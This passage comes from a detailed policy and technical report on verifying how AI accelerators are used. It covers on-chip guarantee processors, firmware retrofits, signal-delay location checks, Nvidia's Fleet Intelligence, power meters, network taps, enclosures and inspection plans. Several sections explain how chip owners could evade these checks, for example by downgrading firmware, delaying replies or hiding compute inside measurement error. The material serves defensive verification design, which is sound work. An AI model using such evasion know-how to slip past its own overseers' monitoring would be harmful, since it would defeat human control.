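The main advantage of designing the feature into the chip is that it can access signals before they cross a cable or connector, where an owner could intercept or replace them. To alter signals inside the chip, an attacker needs equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale, and has to repeat the work on each chip.

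An integrated feature is also harder to remove, because an owner can unplug a separate card but not a circuit that the accelerator needs to run. Petrie and Aarne describe how integration could support tamper response. Designers scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip. These are tiny elements that start out disconnected and form a permanent connection when a high voltage is applied. The chip works only while the antifuses are in the right pattern. If sensors detect a break-in, a pulse changes the pattern and permanently disables the chip. This mechanism has to be designed into the silicon from the start, so it can't be added to finished chips.

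Building the feature into the accelerator also makes the supply chain safer. When a separate workshop adds the monitor, someone can divert accelerators on the way there and use them without it. If the guarantee processor is on the same mask as the accelerator, the factory cannot print one without the other. A thin secure enclosure around the chip could also be added early, so chips would travel unprotected only briefly.

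### What integration costs

Only the manufacturer can do this work. It would have to open proprietary designs to whoever specifies or checks the feature, and give up some performance, chip area or yield. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation demanded it and 20% with strong top-level support. Designers can use these guesses as rough targets.

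The more deeply the feature is integrated into the accelerator, the harder it is for outsiders to audit. If its logic is spread throughout the chip, a foreign inspector would have to understand much of the chip to be sure that it contains no back door. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the guarantee processor to separate blocks with a published design. Inspectors could then pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare the blocks with the published design. They would still have to trust that the proprietary circuits around the blocks send them accurate signals.

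The stock of chips without the feature keeps growing while the new accelerator is being designed, so a programme that relies on building the feature into new chips needs another measure for the years before launch and for the chips made in those years.

### Between the main die and the circuit board

Designers can also place the feature close to the processor without changing the processor's die. Petrie and Aarne discuss putting it in a separate chiplet (a small die in the processor's package), in logic inside the high-bandwidth memory, or in a management controller on the circuit board. In the table, only the forum post's lead times refer to a particular level of change. The other entries follow from what each option requires.

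| Position | Lead time | Data it can observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the main die | Over two years, about three for a major change | Signals inside the processor, memory traffic, instructions | Each accelerator needs its own redesign |
| Separate chiplet | No published estimate; needs a new package | Whatever traffic passes through it | Takes scarce space and may slow memory access |
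| Logic in the memory stack | No published estimate; depends on memory makers | Model weights and other stored data | Memory with suitable processors is still in development |
| Controller on the board | A few months for a simple one | Power use, and memory if the accelerator allows it to read | Off the main data path, so easier to deceive |

The chiplet's practical advantage over a block on the main die is that a different company can design it, a different factory can make it, and several accelerators could use the same one. But the package still needs room for it, and the main die needs a connection that carries the traffic to it. Without that connection, the main die has to change too.

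Memory is an attractive place for the feature because every leading accelerator needs it and only three companies make it. A processor in the memory stack could take snapshots of a model during training, or recompute a random sample of operations to check that the accelerator is doing what its owner claims. Petrie and Aarne report that current stacks have little or no programmable logic, and that Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add it to improve efficiency. Nvidia's roadmap lists "custom HBM" for Feynman, which could be a chance to add such a processor, though Nvidia has not said what will be customised. Supply contracts may limit what can be changed. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion by late October 2026, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

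The closer the feature sits to the processor, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne work this out for encryption, which a guarantee processor could use to control which chips exchange data. They assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the server. Encrypting this traffic would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively. Although dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently, this estimate suggests that developers under ordinary regulation would accept the overhead of encrypting the links between chips, but not of encrypting all memory traffic.

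A board controller avoids this burden by monitoring less. The forum author describes one that computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each set of model weights on its way to the processor and counts the distinct hashes. A server that answers users' questions repeatedly loads the same few models. Training changes the weights constantly, so a huge number of distinct hashes would suggest that the owner is training a model. The author concedes that the method is imperfect. It requires every set of weights to pass through the controller, which an owner with access to the board may be able to prevent.

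### Licensing blocks spread over the die

Petrie's proposal for the die itself, as Ansari summarises it, spreads small security blocks across the whole chip instead of using a central guarantee processor. Each block controls logic that the chip needs to work and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To refill the allowance, the owner needs a licence signed by the authority. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has written permanently into the chip, and it generates a random number so that nobody can reuse an old licence.

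Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A guarantee processor could be a similar size. Petrie and Aarne suggest one powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 core clusters on a Blackwell chip, which would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Area is therefore only a minor objection to either design.

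An attacker who disables one licensing block has thousands left to deal with, but the blocks sit on the chip's surface with no common casing to protect them. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole mechanism. The licensing blocks also do less than a guarantee processor. They can limit how much a chip computes, but an inspector can't use them to find out which model it trained or whether a safety test took place. And because the public key is fixed at manufacture, a government that lost control of the matching private key could not replace the public key on chips already sold.

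Ansari compares both with a third approach, which adapts the performance counters already on chips such as the H100. It is the cheapest of the three and, in his assessment, the weakest, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. He favours adapted counters for domestic rules in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. He also cites Barnett and colleagues, who judge that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness because no working prototypes exist. Until somebody builds a prototype that survives attack, a manufacturer has no finished specification and cannot begin the two to three years of work on the chip.

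## Changing existing chips through software and firmware

An update to software or firmware avoids the two to three years that new silicon takes, because it uses security functions that recent accelerators already have. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimated that chip location verification could start in as little as six months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Installing the update on millions of machines, and finding out why some never respond, will likely take longer than writing it.

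### The steps of a software retrofit

The first step is to list what each chip generation can do. To prove anything to an outsider, a chip needs its own secret key, protected storage for that key, and a processor that can sign messages with it. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips have all three, and single chips of both generations go through the same attestation process in confidential computing, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. It is less clear whether Ampere, the generation from 2020, can do the same. For confidential containers (packaged programs that run inside the protected environment), Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, the H200 and two Blackwell products, but no Ampere chip.

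The manufacturer then writes and signs the update. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and some of them run a system processor that can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Firmware on these cores could observe much more than location. Only Nvidia can sign this firmware, but other companies make some of the parts around the accelerator and sign the firmware for those.

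The update also has to stay installed. An earlier version of the firmware still carries a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it to remove the new function. Devices with rollback protection prevent this by refusing any version older than the minimum recorded in secure memory. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Hopper servers that run firmware 1.8.0 or later in its secure modes have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. An unsupported way might still exist, so a verifier would want someone to test whether the firmware can be downgraded.

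Once owners have installed the update, their chips can send attestations. The verifier compares each one with the values the approved firmware should produce and records the result in a register of serial numbers. The verifier needs this register from the start, because it can't notice a missing chip unless it knows that someone bought it. For chips sold before the register existed, Scher and Thiergart suggest relying on owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers, though they consider these less reliable than adding a feature at the factory.

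Some chips will not respond. They may be broken, switched off or still in a warehouse, or the owner may have moved them or never installed the update. Some missing replies are normal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year.

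Avellar and Grunewald propose following up anomalies with a video inspection or a visit. The verifier could also pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If smugglers had diverted 1% of the chips on the register and couldn't return them in time, 300 requests would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

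Inspection visits alone can fail to reveal that chips have been diverted. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had staged an inspection using non-working replicas with the makers' labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. Requesting a signature from a powered-on chip is a stronger check than reading its label.

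### Locating a chip by signal delay

The landmark, a server at a known place that times the chip's replies, sends a new random number each time so the chip's owner can't prepare a signed reply in advance.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km between landmark and chip:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

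Suppose an owner has registered a chip at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, 30 km from the landmark in Singapore. The chip's reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 600 km from the landmark by fibre. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back by fibre. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. That raises the limit to 900 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

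The 600 km limit is twenty times the true distance. Thirty kilometres of fibre accounts for only 0.3 milliseconds of the round trip, and the rest comes from switches, queues, indirect routes and signing. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a design for checking where websites' servers are, cites earlier measurements in which the edge of the network alone added about 5 milliseconds, the equivalent of 500 km. The verifier can't just subtract this delay, because a cheat with a better connection might avoid it. So the check can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it would be little use for a data centre in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

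Honest owners' chips also reply slowly at times, so the verifier has to set a cut-off that they can still meet. If their slowest replies take 15 milliseconds, a dishonest owner with a direct private line could keep a chip up to 1,500 km away. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes running the check over mobile networks to reduce this slack. In simulation, a 5G service built for low delay cut the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier could reject every reply that came through a 300 km relay. But erasing a chip's key after one late reply would also disable honest owners' hardware. The proposal therefore uses short leases, so that a late reply suspends the chip only until it passes the next check.

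Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes methods that convert each delay into an estimated distance and then calculate the most likely position. These methods are less secure than they look. An owner can delay replies to make the chip seem farther away, so only a short delay proves anything about its location.

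*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a practical test of the simple limits. Delays measured to a cloud GPU ruled out nine of eleven false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. Of the 169 measuring stations that responded, one reported an impossibly short delay because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The other stations exposed the error, but an adversary who controlled several stations could falsify the measurements.

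Petrie and colleagues point out that a landmark very close to the device could locate it precisely. They also suggest letting the device measure the delay itself and sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area, so that it reveals nothing more about its location.

The cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches Transformer's report of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, but both sets of figures come from IAPS, so they don't confirm each other. The method has been demonstrated successfully on H100s, with ordinary cloud servers as landmarks. But the chip industry's American trade association called the location requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives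 told him privately that they could comply. Infobae, which relayed his account from *MIT Technology Review*, adds that they never put this in writing.

A chip cannot reply to the verifier until someone has installed and connected it. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer, so the only sign of a typical theft would be a chip that never replies. The verifier would need to set a deadline for each new chip's first reply and investigate any chip that misses it.

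### Signed records of code and data

Confidential computing can help with the harder goal of establishing what a chip computed. Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using it to document model training. When the machine starts, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the loaded software and of a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all code and data that the developer loads. The developer gives an auditor the complete logs, code and data, and the auditor checks them against the signatures. If the developer altered a file after it was signed, the signature will no longer match.

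This version gives the auditor access to everything, which few companies would accept from a rival's government. Instead, a program inside the protected environment could do the auditor's work and sign a certificate that the training run met the rules. The program might scan the code and measure how the chips are used, or check just one of the developer's claims about the run. A programming interface could also block forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne treat such automation as future development, but they recommend trying it in software first because much of the result could later run on dedicated hardware.

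Even with these records, the owner can still restart the machine with other software and keep no record. This may not matter much if the rule is that every released model must have passed a safety test, because the developer needs the certificate and so has good reason to produce it. It matters a great deal for a limit on training. In the earlier example of 16,000 accelerators over 54 days, suppose the operator has perfect records for 20 hours of each day. The other four hours add up to about 3.5 million chip-hours, more than the 2.8 million that a forbidden run would need.

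Licensing firmware could close part of this gap if a regulator issued each licence only after auditors received the records for the previous period. Owners would then have to account for their chips to keep them running.

In April 2025, Nvidia offered multi-GPU confidential computing only in early access. It did not yet support Nvidia's own Grace CPUs, and it worked within one server but not across several, so it could not cover training runs that use thousands of servers. The mode also blocks other companies' devices from directly accessing the accelerator's memory, so adding monitoring hardware later may require Nvidia to change this.

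### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a software retrofit in commercial use. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of GPUs. Customers install it themselves, and it can read data from a GPU but not change its settings. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no kill switches, back doors or tracking hardware. The announcement did not mention using communication delays to estimate a chip's location, which an Nvidia official described separately. According to TRT World, the software would measure delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips, while Nvidia explored support for Hopper and Ampere.

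The service became generally available in May 2026, at no charge. A program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values produced along with the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only for the last two. Hopper can attest in confidential computing, so its exclusion looks more like a product decision than a hardware limitation.

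Coverage depends on which chips are retrofitted. In September 2025, Blackwell chips made up about 35% of the world's AI computing power, and Blackwell, H100 and H200 together made up about 60%. If computing power doubled every nine months and every new chip were compliant, retrofitting Blackwell alone would have brought any coverage target forward by less than six months. Including the H100 and H200 would have brought it forward by about twelve months.

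The service was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region now had to enrol to be official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, as part of a wider expansion of its export-control compliance programmes. According to the company's statement, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export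 controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as covering only some overseas providers.

TecnoAndroid notes in *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) that Nvidia gave no start date and no exact method for checking location. Nvidia also disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

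Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the end of November. That is equivalent to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The comparison is rough because Epoch's count is older and includes chips from other designers.

Computing power is a better measure of coverage than the number of chips. The 100,000 chips would amount to 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were H100s, and about 260,000 if all were Blackwells. If the total stock triples during 2026, as Epoch expected, it should be near 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Fleet Intelligence would then cover between 0.2% and 0.4% of it, and some of the covered chips may be Hoppers that the service can't attest. At that rate, the stock would grow by an average of about 110,000 H100-equivalents a day, so Fleet Intelligence would cover the equivalent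 of one to three days of new supply.

Nvidia took only five months to go from announcing the service to releasing it generally. Over the next six and a half months, while most customers were free to ignore it, the service reached only a small fraction of the stock of chips. Planners should therefore allow much more time for adoption than for engineering, unless owners must install the update to keep buying chips or to keep their existing ones running.

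### Where software and firmware are enough

A government with authority over Nvidia can order an update, but other states would have to trust code that only Nvidia can sign and servers that Nvidia runs. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could act as back doors, which Nvidia denies. A treaty that included China would also require Huawei to provide equivalent firmware and both sides to let inspectors examine the code.

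The owner also physically holds the chip, so a state can study one in a laboratory for as long as it likes. With a stolen key, it could forge training records as well as location replies. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing did not claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Because every chip has its own key, the attacker would have to repeat the work for each one. Researchers also sometimes find flaws in these protected environments that can be exploited without physical access, and a single flaw could affect a whole generation of chips until the manufacturer repairs it. Sealed enclosures would make physical attacks harder, but a software or firmware update can't add them.

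For export controls, software is probably enough if a register and inspections back it up. The adversary is a smuggler or a company that wants to keep buying chips. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having even if some adversaries can evade it, so long as it makes evasion more expensive. Signed records may also be enough for domestic rules on training, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them.

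For states that might cheat in secret, Petrie and Aarne see protected software as a way to provide some verification while others develop more trustworthy hardware. They would combine it with tamper evidence, independent sensors and intelligence agencies that look for attempts to bypass it. If a state openly leaves the agreement, records and location checks give no protection, because its government can order owners to stop sending them. Licensing firmware would keep working somewhat longer, until the state's engineers found a way past the chip's existing security.

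## Adding monitoring hardware to existing servers

A software or firmware retrofit can be no more secure than the chip it runs on. Separate monitoring hardware avoids this limit because the parties to an agreement can design it together, publish the design and inspect the finished devices before installation. Baker and colleagues add that accelerator makers have commercial reasons to put speed before security, whereas engineers can design a monitor for security alone. However, a device outside the chip has to infer what the chip is doing.

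### What each device can observe

The simplest device is a power meter. The verifier works out how much power the declared work should need and compares that with what the servers drew. It also has to check that the declared work is real, which it can do by rerunning randomly chosen segments of a training run on its own chips. An owner may try to defeat the comparison by declaring code full of useless instructions that the owner's chips never execute. The job then seems to need more chips than it does, and the owner can use the spare chips for something else.

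Any margin of error in the measurements also gives owners room to cheat. Suppose the readings at a data centre with 100,000 chips are accurate to within 5%. The owner could then hide the work of 5,000 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, those chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in 23 days.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. It would reveal the most on links between accelerators, or between an accelerator and its memory. Baker and colleagues think taps there would be very difficult to add, because those links carry terabytes a second, Nvidia's are proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Taps between servers are more practical, since these links carry around 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open standards. But each tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random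 sample of the data.

The verifier reruns some of the sample's recorded instructions on trusted chips and compares the rest with the declared program. Nobody has yet found a general way to prove from such records that a cluster ran *only* the declared program. A tap that can also send data could perform a cruder check by filling most of a cluster's memory with random data and requesting it back, which would leave little room for an undeclared model at that moment.

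Taps also conflict with the software retrofits described earlier, because confidential computing encrypts the traffic that a tap needs to read. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could disclose the keys to secured chips under their own supervision, or turn on confidential computing only for occasional tests.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the boundary of the data centre instead. Their device sits on every cable that enters or leaves it, hashes the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner stores the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If an owner had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 of these checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Optical splitters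 let each side see what the other's processors send, so neither has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

The data centre's boundary is a convenient place for the device because little data crosses it. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each token travels in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, a data centre with 100,000 chips sends out 40 gigabytes a second, which four 100-gigabit-per-second links could carry. The device makes the results of undeclared work hard to smuggle out, but only if physical monitoring rules out every other route, and it does not stop the work from being done inside the building.

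The remaining options replace or add a part inside the server. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to replace. It handles the traffic between servers, can read accelerator memory, and could encrypt or block whatever passes through it. Amazon already installs its own cards in NVL72 racks. However, the 72 accelerators in each rack exchange data over faster links that bypass the card.

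Operators can swap the server management module more easily because it plugs into a slot in many recent servers. It already has access to readings such as power use. A third option is to put a guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot and let it read the accelerator's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the slot's connection carries at most 128 gigabytes a second, so a full copy takes at least 0.6 seconds. The chip can move nearly two terabytes in and out of memory in that time, so the copy would mix older and newer data. The readings also pass through parts the owner might tamper with.

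| Device | Data access | Disruption | Dependence on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Power use and its pattern over time | Low | None |
| Tap at the boundary | All data entering or leaving | Moderate, at a few points | Low; the operator must reroute traffic |
| Tap between servers | Samples of traffic between servers | Moderate, on many cables | Low, unless the traffic is encrypted |
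| Replacement network card | Traffic between servers, possibly memory | High; speed depends on this part | High |
| Replacement management module | Power and board status, possibly memory | Low | Moderate |
| Processor in a spare slot | Memory, if the accelerator permits it | Low if a slot is free | Moderate |

The ratings for disruption and dependence are rough judgements. They are based on Petrie and Aarne's view that if performance depends on a part, that part needs closer cooperation with the companies that make and run the servers.

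### Links fast enough for text and too slow for training

Even if a verifier cannot tell what chips compute, it could restrict fast links to small groups of chips, called pods, and allow only slow links between pods, as in the earlier example of 128 accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes a pod with fixed membership from a more flexible version that caps the number of linked chips or the total bandwidth between them. In an existing data centre, technicians could create fixed pods by removing the network cables between groups of servers and leaving each group one metered connection. The flexible version needs something like a replacement network card, which would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it.

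Scher and Thiergart want the slow link to make large training runs about 100 times slower. An illustrative calculation shows whether a pod could still serve users under such a limit. Take a pod of 128 chips that produces text at the rate assumed above:

128 chips × 2,000 tokens a second × 200 bytes = 51 megabytes a second

Now suppose many such pods together train a model the size of the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. Each pod holds a full copy of the model, and after every training step it has to share its proposed change to each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the pod must send at least:

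405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes per step

If a training step takes ten seconds on a fast network, the pod needs 81 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, about 1,600 times the 51 megabytes a second it needs to serve text. At the serving rate, each exchange would take 4.4 hours. The verifier could cap the link at 810 megabytes a second, 16 times what serving requires, and still slow training by a factor of 100.

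Training methods that communicate less could close this gap. If each pod trains alone for 500 steps before sharing its changes, it sends 810 gigabytes every 5,000 seconds, or 162 megabytes a second, which is well within the limit. If the developer also compresses the changes to a quarter of their size, the pod needs 41 megabytes a second. That is less than it uses to serve text, so any limit that lets the pod serve text at full speed would also let it train.

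It isn't clear that anyone could train a frontier model this way. The longer pods train separately, the more their models diverge, and the largest distributed run Ansari cites produced a model about a fortieth the size of the one in this example. But a treaty limit would give developers a strong reason to improve these methods.

The verifier could respond with a tighter limit, because most of the 200 bytes per token is packaging that equipment outside the pod could add. At four bytes per token, the pod would send only one megabyte a second, and sharing even the compressed changes would take 2.3 days instead of 83 minutes. Only outgoing data would need such a tight limit, because pods can't train together unless each one can send its changes. Prompts and new models could still come in quickly, but the limit would hinder services that send out images or video. Petrie and Aarne's alternative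 of delaying traffic by a few seconds would disrupt pods that share changes at every step, but would barely affect pods that share them every 83 minutes.

The limit on pod size also has to hold. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a pod of 128 chips would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ operations, while a pod of 1,152 would need about 100 days. Most pods are now small because they are connected by copper cables, which reach only about a metre at current speeds and so limit a pod to one rack of 72 to 144 chips, according to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026). Optical links could connect more than 1,152 chips and make serving large models more efficient, so operators will have commercial reasons to want pods that exceed this kind of limit.

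### Enclosing the hardware

An attached device is of little use if the owner can disconnect it or feed it false signals. A secure enclosure can surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or even the whole data centre. Petrie and colleagues allow for several chips in one enclosure, managed by one guarantee processor. Larger enclosures suit retrofits better because many servers and racks come in standard sizes, so the enclosures need less adaptation to each accelerator. But an attacker who opens a large enclosure gains access to all the chips in it, and a larger surface offers more places to break in.

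Heat is a problem for enclosures of every size, since a Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts and the chips in one NVL72 rack can give off about 86 kilowatts. An enclosure around a bare chip has to be thin and conduct heat well, because it sits between the chip and its cooler. An enclosure around an air-cooled server needs openings for airflow. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. They also suggest using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

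Maintenance may be harder to solve, because technicians need to open enclosures when something breaks. Two figures give a rough range for how often that happens. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3 training run to calculate a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. The study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that technicians replaced only 0.45% of GPUs a year.

| Enclosure | Chips inside | Failures a year, at Meta's rate | GPU replacements a year |
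|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 1 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Server | 8 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Rack | 72 | 13 | 0.3 |

The higher rate probably overstates how often technicians would open an enclosure, because a restart clears some failures. The lower rate counts only GPU failures. Technicians might therefore open a rack-level enclosure anywhere from once every three years to about once a month. Operators could instead install spare chips and leave failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where chips pass data to their neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes.

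A retrofitted enclosure could also disable the accelerator when sensors detect a break-in. Capacitors charged during normal operation would release a damaging voltage into the chip, which requires no change to the processor die. The sensors need a battery so that they keep working when someone cuts the power. A false alarm would destroy an honest owner's hardware. If one server enclosure in 10,000 misfired each year, a programme covering 2.5 million servers would lose 250 of them annually.

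If evidence of tampering is enough, the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections are a simpler substitute, and data centres usually have cameras already. Seals can cover just the points that matter, such as the screws of a server case or the connector of a power meter, so they don't block airflow. When a part fails, an inspector can watch the repair and attach a new seal. People have found ways to open some older seals without leaving a trace, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several kinds of protection.

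### From prototype to repeat inspection

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilot projects, then having world-class testers attack the hardware, and only then manufacturing it. A full programme for existing servers would run roughly as follows.

1. Engineers build a prototype and try it on a few working servers, to learn what it can measure and whether it slows them down.
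2. Outside specialists try to defeat it. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition or teams from intelligence agencies.
3. Factories produce the devices. Each side oversees production, scans finished devices and takes a random sample apart to look for hidden functions.
4. Owners declare every server, and inspectors check the declarations. This census can start on the first day, because it doesn't depend on the device.
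5. Technicians install the devices and run a known workload on each server to confirm that the readings are right.
6. Inspectors attach seals, record each one and switch on the cameras.
7. Inspectors return without much warning to check randomly chosen servers.

Only the installation step needs a technician at every server, so its labour is easy to estimate. Assume 20 million chips, eight chips to a server, two technician-hours per server and 1,800 working hours in a year:

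20 million ÷ 8 = 2.5 million servers

2.5 million × 2 hours = 5 million technician-hours

5 million ÷ 1,800 ≈ 2,800 technician-years

The chip count is Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million, rounded. The other numbers are assumptions, and the two-hour figure is not based on any trial. An NVL72 tray holds four accelerators instead of eight. If every server held four and took four hours, the work would take about 11,000 technician-years, which is still a modest workforce for a programme backed by several governments. In the original example, 5,600 technicians would finish in six months.

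Other steps could easily take longer. Suppose operators agree to take 1% of their servers out of service at a time. If each server is out for a day, the programme takes 100 days. If operators insist on a week of tests before they trust a modified server with paying customers, the programme takes almost two years, however many technicians are available.

The amount of manufacturing depends on the device. Installing one power meter per server would require 2.5 million meters. One per rack would require far fewer, but the measurements would have larger errors. An NVL72 has one network card for each accelerator, so replacing the cards across the whole stock could require 20 million advanced chips, and the factories that make such chips already have customers for them. Adversarial testing has no fixed length, because engineers must return to the prototype if testers find a serious flaw.

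Technicians also need permission to enter the sites. Many sites hold trade secrets or military work, so governments would have to agree on who may go in, who accompanies them and what tools they may carry. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Someone would have to find the other 4.5 million, about 560,000 servers' worth, before technicians could modify them.

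The number of repeat inspections depends on the smallest violation that matters. A cheat who wants 16,000 chips has to tamper with 2,000 servers, or 0.08% of the 2.5 million. Inspectors need to check about 3,700 servers at random for a 95% chance of checking at least one tampered server. If they recognise a tampered seal only half the time, they need to check about 7,500.

### Faster than a redesign, but weaker

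Hardware retrofits save time mainly because they don't change the accelerator. Nobody has to redesign its die, which takes two to three years, or wait for a manufacturer's next design freeze. One device can also monitor several kinds of chip. A power meter, for example, works in much the same way on a server from Nvidia, Google or Huawei. A monitor that observes the accelerator only from the outside needs little confidential information from the chip's designer.

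A retrofit also avoids the wait for new chips to displace old ones. Modifying half of the existing computing power saves one doubling time, or about nine months. The alternative is to scrap insecure chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The drawback of attached devices is that they give the verifier poorer data. A power meter cannot identify a model, and a tap between servers misses data sent between chips inside the same server. Baker and colleagues conclude that attached devices suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing. They expect the tolerable share to shrink as the stock of chips grows and as developers need less computation to reach a given capability. Devices that are adequate for the first years of a treaty may therefore need to be replaced with stronger ones.

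A retrofit is also easier to separate from the chip than a function built into the die, and someone may divert chips before technicians install the retrofit. Guards can escort new chips to the workshop. But chips already in use have been with their owners for years, and some may have disappeared before the census began.

To make up for such weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. If fully developed, each layer could check both that declared work is what its owner says it is and that no large-scale work goes undeclared.

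The layers of verification also make one another harder to evade. To defeat the monitors on thousands of servers, a state needs engineers and technicians, any of whom might reveal the violation. Developing a large model can also involve hundreds of people (Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3). This protection weakens if AI takes over more of the work, because a violation then needs fewer people.

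### What exists so far

No publicly known device for verifying AI agreements seems to have had a large trial in a working data centre. The closest to a retrofit is an early FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025. It takes high-resolution power measurements, but no figures seem to have been published for how accurately it can identify a workload.

Cankaya and colleagues had tested their boundary device only in simulation when they published in 2026. Their Python program handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the data centre in the earlier example. That is a poor guide to the eventual speed, since other engineers have built hardware that rewrites network traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, starting with one server for the AI model and another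 for the checks.

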